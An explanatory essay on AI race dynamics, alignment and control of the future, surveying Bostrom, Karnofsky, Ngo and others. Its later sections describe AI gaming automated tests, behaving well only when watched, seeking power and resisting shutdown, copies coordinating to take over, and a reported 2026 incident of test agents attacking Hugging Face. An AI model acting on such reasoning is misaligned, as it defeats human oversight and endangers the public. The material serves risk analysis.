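# Who builds powerful AI first, how they use it, and whether humanity keeps control of the future

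## What does it mean for humanity to keep control of the future?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as writing, programming, planning and scientific research. Several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, have said they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers, AI researchers and policy writers has studied what would happen if someone succeeded. They often argue that the value of the long-run future depends on whether powerful AI does what its makers intend, who builds it first and with what aims, and what they then do with it.

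The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI may give whoever controls it very great power, possibly more than everyone else has together.
2. The people who build it may or may not be able to control it.
3. If they do control it, their aims and choices decide what the AI does.
4. The result may last for a very long time.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a precedent for setting out a case like this. It breaks the worry about AI with dangerous goals of its own into six premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find the premise that fails, and critics have rejected quite different premises.

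Because the list relies on the word "may", the argument gives a reason for concern rather than a forecast. Premise 2 also covers two cases. In one, the first developer (the company, state or coalition that first builds AI able to do most important intellectual work better than people) loses control of its AI, and its good intentions matter little compared with how careful it was beforehand. In the other, the AI obeys, and the developer's intentions matter a great deal. So it can matter who is first in both cases. Someone worried about losing control would hope for a cautious developer, while someone worried about an obedient AI in bad hands would hope for a decent one that others can restrain, and the same developer won't necessarily be both.

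### Who holds control

Control of the future is the ability to decide how the long run turns out and to keep revising that decision. Nobody fully has this ability today, because wars, markets and accidents also shape history. For humanity to keep control therefore means only that what happens continues to depend on what people want and do, and that people can still undo their mistakes. Being able to revise matters as much as being able to decide, because a generation that fixed everything permanently, however wisely, would leave its descendants without control.

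The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used gorillas to explain what losing control of the future would be like. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The comparison also helps distinguish control from welfare, because gorillas in a well-run reserve may live comfortably but have no say in whether it stays open.

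Control of the future could be held in at least three ways, though people often speak only of humanity keeping or losing it. AI systems could hold it against human wishes, which is an AI takeover. One person or a small group could hold it through AI that obeys them, which is a human takeover. Or people in general could hold it, through many people and institutions that can check and replace one another. If a single ruler commanded a perfectly obedient AI, a human would be in control, but nearly everyone else would be unable to change how things turn out, as in an AI takeover. That similarity is what matters for the definition of humanity keeping control. Whether a human ruler would produce a better world than an AI with strange goals is a separate and disputed question.

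Humanity could also lose control without anyone being killed. Holden Karnofsky's *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on Cold Takes, describes the defeat of humanity as AIs gaining control of the world, so that they determine what happens in it and humans no longer do. The AIs might kill people or simply contain them. The third case, control by people in general, has dangers too. Spreading power widely protects against a tyrant, but not against a danger Karnofsky takes from Bostrom, that anybody with basic training might be able to kill millions if tools for tinkering with biology became good enough and common enough.

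### Obedient to whom?

Most technical work on AI safety is about how the makers of an AI can control it. This goal is usually called *alignment*. The word has a narrow and a broad sense, and the difference is important to the argument.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment narrowly. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned AI can still misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, make moral errors, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property *intent alignment*. In the broad sense, called *value alignment*, an AI pursues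 what is good, whoever is directing it.

Take a system that does the administrative work of a state. It drafts orders, sorts intelligence reports and assigns police and troops, and it tries to do whatever the head of government wants. An elected government asks it to plan the evacuation of a flooded province and to stay within what the courts allow, and it does so. A year later a general seizes the palace, along with the passwords. He asks for a list of the officials most likely to resist him, a plan for replacing them before morning and a way to keep the broadcasters quiet. The system does this just as diligently. Nobody has altered its code. It was intent-aligned under the elected government and it is intent-aligned under the usurper, because H in Christiano's definition is a blank that anyone can fill. (An illegitimate seizure of power that advanced AI makes possible is an AI-enabled coup.)

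A value-aligned system would have refused the general. But if it acts on its own view of the good, it may also refuse to help an elected government do something foolish that voters want. Some control over the future will then have moved from the voters to the system, or to whoever decided what it counts as good. Value alignment could therefore produce an excellent future that people don't control, while intent alignment gives someone control without determining who. A compromise, such as a system that obeys only lawful orders, would still require someone to decide what is lawful just after a coup.

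Christiano defined intent alignment narrowly on purpose. He wrote that getting an AI to try to do the right thing is a separate problem from figuring out which thing is right, and he thought many of the problems that a broader definition would include were much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Under his definition, a complete solution to intent alignment would settle premise 2 but not premise 3. The essay *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* builds on a list by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who included misuse, inequality and the chain of command among the problems that perfect alignment techniques would not remove. It recommends working on the values of the people likely to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do. Another essay, *Alignment is not all you need*, adds that developers might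 have a solution and fail to apply it properly, and that those who slow down to be safe risk losing ground to those who don't.

### How the argument developed

Bostrom had made most of this argument eleven years before *Superintelligence*. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that a superintelligence would do research better than any human and would therefore soon develop almost any technology that people can already foresee, including weapons probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power. It added that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The first superintelligence might then well have no rival and be able to bring about almost any outcome and stop anyone who interfered, which is a strong form of premise 1.

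Bostrom went on to describe two ways things could go wrong. The creators might build the machine to serve only themselves or those who had commissioned it. Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, so that it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom classed both as failures to give the machine a philanthropic goal. In later terminology, however, the selfish project succeeds at intent alignment, while the paperclip project is the standard example of failing at it.

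Bostrom's 2003 paper also gives an argument for premise 4. An agent whose top goal is X will not willingly turn itself into one whose top goal is Y, because that would make X less likely, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly. The same reasoning would keep a machine loyal to a small clique. Bostrom limited the claim to machines with an explicit, clearly identified top goal and recommended building them that way. But modern AI development, as Karnofsky describes it in his Cold Takes overview, relies on training by trial and error, and nobody writes the goal down in the system. The argument therefore applies poorly to present methods, and anyone who believes that the result will last needs other grounds.

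Bostrom also concluded in the paper that the overall risk seemed smallest if humanity built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could then help with other dangers such as warfare with advanced nanotechnology. He thought that making sure everyone got a share of the benefits mattered more than the exact size of each share, since the benefits might be so vast that even a tiny share would secure a very long and very good life.

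In his 2014 book, Bostrom described the problem in economic terms. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't, as when a house buyer pays someone else to view houses. According to a summary of the relevant chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the first superintelligence project would face two such problems. First, the sponsors, perhaps governments, must make sure that the engineers they hire carry out the project as the sponsors wish. This is an ordinary problem with familiar remedies, such as oversight and well-designed pay. Second, the engineers must make sure that the AI pursues the goals they intend, even once it surpasses them. Bostrom called this the control problem and gave it most of his attention, since failure could end in catastrophe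 for everyone. He also held that any remedy has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others.

The two agency problems are between the sponsor and the developer, and between the developer and the AI. If both are solved, the AI does what the sponsor wants. Neither covers whether the sponsor acts for anyone else, which was half of the danger Bostrom described in 2003. Citizens and their government are also principal and agent, and so, more loosely, are humanity and whichever company builds powerful AI first. A human takeover is a failure in this third relationship, between the sponsor and the people it is supposed to act for, and it can happen even if the other two problems are solved.

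Karnofsky's overview on Cold Takes puts this link back, among much else. He wanted issues that could make the future durably and dramatically different, depending on how people handle the arrival of AI able to speed up science enormously, and he came up with six:

- Misaligned AI: systems with goals of their own displace humans as the ones who determine how things go.
- Power imbalances: if AI packs centuries of scientific progress into months, a lead of a few months could leave one country or coalition with technology effectively hundreds of years ahead.
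- Early applications: it may matter for a long time whether people first use advanced AI for education and truth-seeking or for manipulative persuasion.
- New life forms: if software can be a person, somebody has to decide what rights it has, and whether a voter who makes a billion copies of herself gets a billion votes.
- Persistent policies and norms: a society that treats animals well might carry that attitude through a technological explosion, and a callous one might carry its callousness.
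- Speed: societies may simply adapt badly to very rapid change, in which case slowing it down would help with several of the other issues.

The list covers more than the four premises. Early applications, for instance, could shape the future without anybody gaining overwhelming power. Karnofsky put misaligned AI at the top, partly because the other five problems seem irrelevant if it happens. That shows only that an AI takeover would be very bad, and how to divide one's effort also depends on how likely each problem is and how much anyone can do about it. Karnofsky addresses both, saying that misalignment seems likely to him by default and that wider understanding of the risk would improve the odds of avoiding it.

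He was torn about power imbalances. He called it enormously important who leads, and was confident that it would be good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them. Person A says she must build the technology before B does, B says the same about A, and nothing either has done so far shows how they would behave with enormous power. The one test he proposed was whether a developer will reduce everyone's risk even when that hurts its own chances of leading. It's a sensible test, but developers who pass it become less likely to be first.

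### Three doctrines

By 2025 the argument had supporters and opponents well beyond philosophy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts their views into three camps. The paper is not neutral, since its writers work at ControlAI and Conjecture and end with a call for urgent international restraint. Its classification is still useful because it shows where each camp disagrees with the argument.

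Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. They think AI that does AI research would turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. The leader would use that lead to develop new weapons and could then easily disable its rivals. Adherents accept premises 1, 3 and 4. They deny, or at least set aside, the "may not" in premise 2, since their plan assumes that the winner can keep its superintelligence under control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, is the clearest example.

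Adherents of the *extinction doctrine*, the best known of whom is the long-time AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also expect fast progress and enormous power. But they reject the other half of premise 2 because they think the makers will not be in control. In their view, premise 3 then doesn't apply, because the power goes to the AI no matter who built it, and the outcome is irreversible. The two camps are closer than their names suggest. Amadori and colleagues report that nearly all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near future agree that an unaligned one would be impossible to control. They disagree about whether somebody will find a dependable method of alignment in time.

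Those who hold the *replacement doctrine* deny premise 1. They expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but not to let any one actor prevail over the rest or to wipe anyone out. They expect states to survive and people to remain in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. If no one gains overwhelming power, no one can lock in the long-run future either, so premise 4 is much weaker. Many of them, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also expect slower progress, but one can hold either belief without the other. Some in the camp fear a milder version of what the argument predicts. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, for example, compare a fully automated economy to an oil state, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because the wealth doesn't come from the citizens' work.

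People fit the scheme less well than positions do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appears under all three headings. He hopes that democracies can turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe (including from misuse by people) between 10% and 25%, and has written an essay in which AI transforms medicine and work while the political order survives. These views need not contradict each other, because someone unsure which premises hold will sound like a member of a different camp depending on the question.

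None of the three camps depends on denying premise 3, that those who control the AI decide what it does, but one can doubt it. A company or a government may hand over one decision after another because its competitors have done so and it would otherwise fall behind, until its aims have very little effect on what happens. Amadori and colleagues classify this gradual handover under extinction, as another way for humans to lose control of AI. That classification is awkward, since every system involved might be doing exactly what its operator asked.

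## Would being first give a lasting lead?

Premise 1 of the argument holds that advanced AI may give whoever controls it very great power. That may sound odd to anyone who has followed the industry lately, because rivals usually overtake the leading model within months. People who think the first developer could still gain a decisive strategic advantage have a chain of events in mind:

1. AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI.
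2. Progress speeds up sharply for whoever has those systems, which is the start of an intelligence explosion.
3. The leader sets its much better AI to work on other technology, including weapons.
4. The new technology overcomes the defences of every rival, nuclear deterrence included.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes, "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage." Whether he is right depends on how long leads are, how much they could grow, and what a much better AI would let its owner do.

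### What four months could be worth

Suppose AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every four months, and one developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader's AI is then always twice as capable as the rival's. Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough to do the research itself, and the leader's progress then runs ten times faster. The rival needs four months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in forty. That is ten doublings, which makes the leader's AI 1,024 times as capable as the rival's, rather than twice.

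The rival's research then speeds up tenfold too, but the rival is still four months behind. As long as both sides keep up the faster pace, four months of research produces ten doublings. An intelligence explosion can therefore make a lead represent far more progress without making it any longer.

The example assumes that nobody steals the leader's work, that neither a shortage of computing power nor waiting for experiments holds up research, and that no rival interferes, for instance by sabotaging data centres. Relaxing these assumptions changes the answer a lot. The table shows the leader's advantage four months after its research speeds up.

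| What happens to the leader's research | Doublings ahead | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It never speeds up | 1 | 2 |
| It runs three times faster | 3 | 8 |
| It runs ten times faster throughout | 10 | 1,024 |
| It runs ten times faster for one month, then returns to normal because computing power is short | 3.25 | about 10 |
| It runs ten times faster, but the rival copies each new system a month later | 2.5 | about 6 |

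If the burst lasts only a month, the advantage it gives is temporary. The rival gets its own burst when it reaches the same point, and when that burst ends, the leader's advantage returns to a factor of 2.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead had changed hands another 17 times by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

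These figures count models, so they exaggerate the turnover between companies. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, OpenAI's o1 comes right after its o1-mini, and o3-pro right after o3. Still, the gaps between companies can be tiny. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead amounts to less than a month of progress. It is also well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3, for example, runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

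The gap between countries seems to be wider. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They also noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, had surprised analysts that year by catching up so quickly. So the four-month lead in the example is longer than any single model has held since GPT-4, but possibly shorter than the American lead over China. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead would amount to fifteen doublings, a factor of about 33,000. No one could tell from these figures whether a developer was keeping its best system to itself.

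So far, faster progress hasn't meant longer leads. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that capabilities improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, yet GPT-4's year at the top came before the acceleration. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and by the end of March 2025 a reasoning model from Google DeepMind held the record. Because a method that every developer adopts speeds them all up, a decisive lead would require a speed-up that rivals don't get until much later.

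Narayanan and Kapoor expect knowledge to continue spreading, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and nobody can keep secrets among that many people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions a related view, that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Both points are weaker once AI does most of the research. Fewer people would then need to know the secrets, and a month's delay in stealing them would leave the thief ten months of ordinary progress behind. The thief would also need enough chips to run what they stole.

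### Could research run ten times faster?

AI has long helped to improve AI, and this feedback loop needn't lead to an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when this loop would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, though most people use the phrase more loosely.

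Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. (By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, usually for the worse, because researchers find the easy ideas first. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

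a + (b × c) > 1

where *a* is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability. If *a* were 0.4 and *c* were 0.5, for instance, *b* would have to be above 1.2. When the total is below 1, growth fades unless someone keeps adding researchers or chips. At exactly 1 it is steadily exponential. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* by itself is well below 1, so everything depends on how much AI adds.

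Using the data they had, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%. On that estimate, AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The 9% rests on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change that conclusion.

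The example of the four-month lead needs only a large speed-up that lasts for a while. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, productivity would rise tenfold after about 27 points, which is nearly two years at the recent pace. At 15%, it would take about 17 points, or some 14 months. Progress would rise less than tenfold, because later discoveries are harder. The speed-up could also be gradual. A rival one point behind would be only about 9% less productive, which hardly anyone would notice. If the rival follows the same path, it would stay the same number of months behind, but each month would come to represent more progress.

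Even the developers might not notice when AI self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, each improvement speeds up further research more than the added difficulty slows it, so gains compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, a developer can cross that threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be very fast without anyone having crossed it.

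The main reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up is that AI may not be able to accelerate every part of research. If experiments that need scarce chips took up a fifth of the time, research would become only five times faster even if everything else were instant. A tenfold speed-up requires the slow parts to take up no more than a tenth of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, computing power for experiments and for running the AI systems that do the research, and good data. How much these limit progress is still disputed. If computing power is the limit, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most chips, who may not be whoever automated research first.

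### From better AI to better technology

A developer with much better AI doesn't yet have power over anyone. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that such a developer would soon have much better technology of other kinds. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total mental work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort would grow much faster, and they think this would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would then take three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima, less than the lead in the example.

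MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate unevenly, with mathematics and computer science moving fastest while drug development is still held back by slow and expensive trials. Many AI researchers share at least some of these expectations. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Because the survey only records what experts believed, it can't establish how long physical work such as building a factory would take.

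JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI make a similar complaint about predictions of nanotechnology and giant solar collectors in space. According to Epoch AI's summary, they think such predictions often rest entirely on AI becoming more capable, with no serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become very good at the narrow tasks of AI research without improving nearly as much at anything else, so a thousandfold lead in designing algorithms could come with a much smaller lead in designing submarines.

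Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which people should treat like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They say its benefits and dangers come when people deploy it, and that a new model affects society slowly because companies have to turn it into products, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improving AI wouldn't remove these obstacles, because the obstacles lie outside the AI.

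Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that who invents something first matters little in competition between states. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces their emphasis on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). On this view, the American advantage over China in 2025 lay more in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training than in a few months' lead in models. A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) likewise says that AGI wouldn't automatically give the United States or China dominance, since either state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence.

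The economic side of this argument is convincing, because electricity and computers did take decades to change how most people work. The argument is less convincing for military power. The Manhattan Project didn't require hospitals or farms to reorganise, and a government could use AI in a few laboratories and weapons plants long before most businesses had adopted it. The reply *AI is not normal technology* argues more generally that effects that arrive gradually at first may still be quite unlike those of earlier technologies.

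Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early warning systems for it. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. A year later, with the estimated strength of the self-improvement loop at 9% against a threshold of 15%, that judgement looks too confident, though their point about obstacles outside the laboratory doesn't depend on it. They argue against a sudden victory, but they decline to predict what happens after the slow transition they describe, which leaves open whether someone might win slowly.

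### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to anyone hoping to dominate the world, because a state that can destroy its enemy's cities doesn't have to match its enemy's army. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries by other means, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome nuclear deterrence as well. The paper suggests that AI might make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines can be found, locate every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to threaten most countries, since most have no nuclear weapons.

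In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely, even with superintelligence. The leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions. If a thousand independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, there would be only a 37% chance that all succeeded. Real plans have backups, so the true odds could be better, but an attacker would have no good way of knowing by how much.

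Defenders have many ways to respond, often without advanced AI of their own. They can build decoys, cut their command systems off from outside networks, or choose their moves by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict without information it can't get. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. Fearon uses North Korea to show what even a small arsenal can do. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

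Fearon's argument is strong against a leader who wants to be certain a first strike would succeed. It's weaker on timing, because relocating submarines and building new weapons takes years, and he concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike until the other side adapts. In the worked example, the rival has four months. But the leader also has to build and install its sensors and interceptors, and physical production may be slow for both. The outcome here depends on whether the leader can do that before the rival deploys countermeasures, some of which, like decoys, are fairly cheap.

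Fearon makes an exception for AI that could reliably brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force. He offers no countermeasure to this, though he finds the idea fanciful. A less extreme version, in which AI helps bribe or deceive a few officers, deserves more attention than he gives it. Nuclear weapons also do nothing to stop the country leading in AI from using it against its own citizens.

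Even a real monopoly doesn't secure a lasting lead unless its owner is willing to use it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed using them to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, but the American government didn't do it.

### Winning without a leap

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI and economic growth, has argued that one state could outgrow the rest of the world without any sudden leap. Suppose a state produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI lets its economy grow by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After a little over fourteen years, it would produce nine-tenths of the total. This could happen without a war, and there may be no single week in which the balance of power obviously changes.

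Rivals would presumably copy the technology and start growing quickly themselves. How far their delay sets them back depends on the rate of growth, just as it did for the two AI developers. A two-year delay puts them behind by two years of growth, which is 6% when economies grow by 3% a year, 69% when they grow by 30%, and a factor of four when output doubles every year. If the growth rate stays constant, rivals keep their share of the world economy once they match the leader's rate, but if growth keeps accelerating, the same delay leaves them further and further behind.

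Growth of this kind has no precedent. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that annual growth averaged below 3% during the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI would bring even 10%, because the slowest sectors hold back the rest. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, AI might be different because many capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, so a country could add workers by adding chips. It would still need electricity, mines and machines, and probably robots for the physical work, and nobody knows how fast those could increase.

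Fearon doesn't think economic size would decide much, since no amount of growth makes it safe to invade a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. He is probably right about territory, but a country can be safe from invasion and still have almost no influence beyond its borders. If one state produced 90% of the world's output, other nuclear-armed states could still protect their capitals, but they would find it much harder to use their weapons to claim a share of the resources in space or to influence how that state used its AI.

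## How could the first developer lose control of its own AI?

A lead in AI helps a developer only if the AI does what the developer wants. If the company with the four-month head start can't control its systems, the extra progress benefits the systems instead, and the company ends up no better off than the rival it beat. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that it isn't enough for a country to build advanced AI first, because moving too quickly and carelessly could mean catastrophe for everyone.

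### Why an AI might work against its maker

Training by trial and error shapes an AI's behaviour directly but its aims only indirectly. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by running its code through automatic tests and reinforcing whatever passes. An assistant that tries to write working code will do well, but so will one that tries to pass the tests by any available means. The two get the same score when they write the same code, and the second can score higher when a trick passes the tests without working code. The company may end up with the second assistant while believing it has the first. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks something similar could happen with much more capable systems. He argues in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) that realistic training could plausibly give AGI misaligned goals, partly because a system can sometimes earn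 more reward by deceiving the people who score it.

An AI with an unintended aim could seek power even if the aim itself has nothing to do with power, because money, computing power, information and the freedom to keep running are useful for almost any aim. A system that plans well and puts achieving its aim ahead of having permission therefore has a reason to acquire these things and avoid shutdown, whether it aims to prove theorems or make paperclips. This reasoning is weaker for modest, short-lived aims. An assistant that only wants to finish one job by Friday would gain little from taking over the world, and would probably be caught if it tried.

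Testing is less reassuring than it may seem, because an AI with bad aims has a reason to behave well whenever it can tell that people are watching. Suppose a trustworthy system passes every test, while an untrustworthy one gives itself away in each test with probability *s*. After *n* clean tests,

odds that it is untrustworthy = earlier odds × (1 − s)ⁿ

An AI's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it is trustworthy if it is better at recognising tests. If the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is untrustworthy, and such a system would slip up in one of every hundred tests, then 100 clean tests reduce the chance to about 4%. If such a system recognised tests well enough to slip up in only one of every ten thousand, the same clean record would reduce the chance only to 9.9%.

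### Two routes and four factors

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) describes two ways AIs with such aims could get from a company's servers to control of the world. In one, a single AGI gains power through technological breakthroughs and seizes control. In the other, several misaligned AGIs gain influence and eventually become more powerful than people and the aligned AIs.

The first route is the intelligence explosion again, except that the AI keeps the winnings. It depends on the same doubtful step from better AI to overwhelming technology, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power apply to an AI as much as to a state. The second route doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. Companies and governments give AI systems access to accounts, laboratories and weapons because the systems are useful, so the systems already have much of the power they need before anyone discovers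 what they are aiming at. (People could also lose influence gradually to systems that do exactly what their users ask, which is a separate problem.)

Ngo names four factors that determine whether either route leads to disaster. One is the speed of AI development, which matters mainly relative to how quickly people react. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo expected a noticeable build-up to AGI but wasn't sure it would last more than a couple of years. He noted that the world needed decades to take global warming seriously, and that even the coronavirus took months or years to change how people thought.

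Control also depends on transparency, meaning how well people can understand what an AI is doing and why. If developers could read an AI's aims directly, they wouldn't have to infer them from its behaviour, and the problem with testing would mostly disappear. The closest they have now is the chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. These notes can be very informative, but nobody can guarantee that they are complete or honest.

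Developers can also constrain deployment, for instance by keeping a system off the internet, limiting how many copies run at once or requiring a person to approve important actions. These constraints would make both routes harder, but they also make the AI less useful, and competition may tempt a developer to loosen them. The remaining factor is therefore human coordination, both political and economic, because one company's restraint doesn't stop another from releasing a dangerous system.

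The factors affect one another. Slow development gives people time to improve the other three, and poor transparency makes coordination harder because nobody can prove to a sceptical government that a system is dangerous. Ngo doesn't think having many AGIs would make people much safer. He told Filan that a developer can copy a trained model very cheaply, and that if the first copy is misaligned, the rest will be too.

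### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI might be able to take over through the number of its copies, even if it never becomes more capable than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power needed to train the first one could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

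The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies with the same hardware. If they earned enough to double their hardware every year, 300 million copies would become 2.4 billion in three years. The starting number is very uncertain because it depends on how much less computing power it takes to run a model than to train it, and running a model that reasons at length before answering takes more. But the argument would still hold for a much smaller starting population, as long as it could grow.

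Karnofsky accepts that people could make an AI takeover harder by switching off servers, but he thinks a large population of AIs could probably find computers that were safe from shutdown. For instance, they could recruit human allies to rent computers for them, or appear to do a company's work while doing something else. He also thinks there may be warning signs but little time to act on them, because AIs might behave peacefully until they saw a real chance of winning together, as people often do in civil wars and revolutions.

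A more hopeful reply is that many companies and countries will have powerful AI, so no single system can overpower the rest. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power won't help if the AIs side with one another against people. He simply assumes that they would, though his argument depends on it. Millions of human employees could ruin their employers by acting together, but they hardly ever do. Karnofsky's argument shows what a population of AIs could do if it had hostile aims and coordinated well, but not that either condition is likely.

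Karnofsky also doesn't think an AI takeover would necessarily kill everyone. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he said that AIs might need only a very small share of their resources to leave people a pleasant life on Earth. Humanity would still have lost control of the future, like the gorillas in Bostrom's analogy.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

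An incident in July 2026 provided some real evidence about coordination between AI systems. OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

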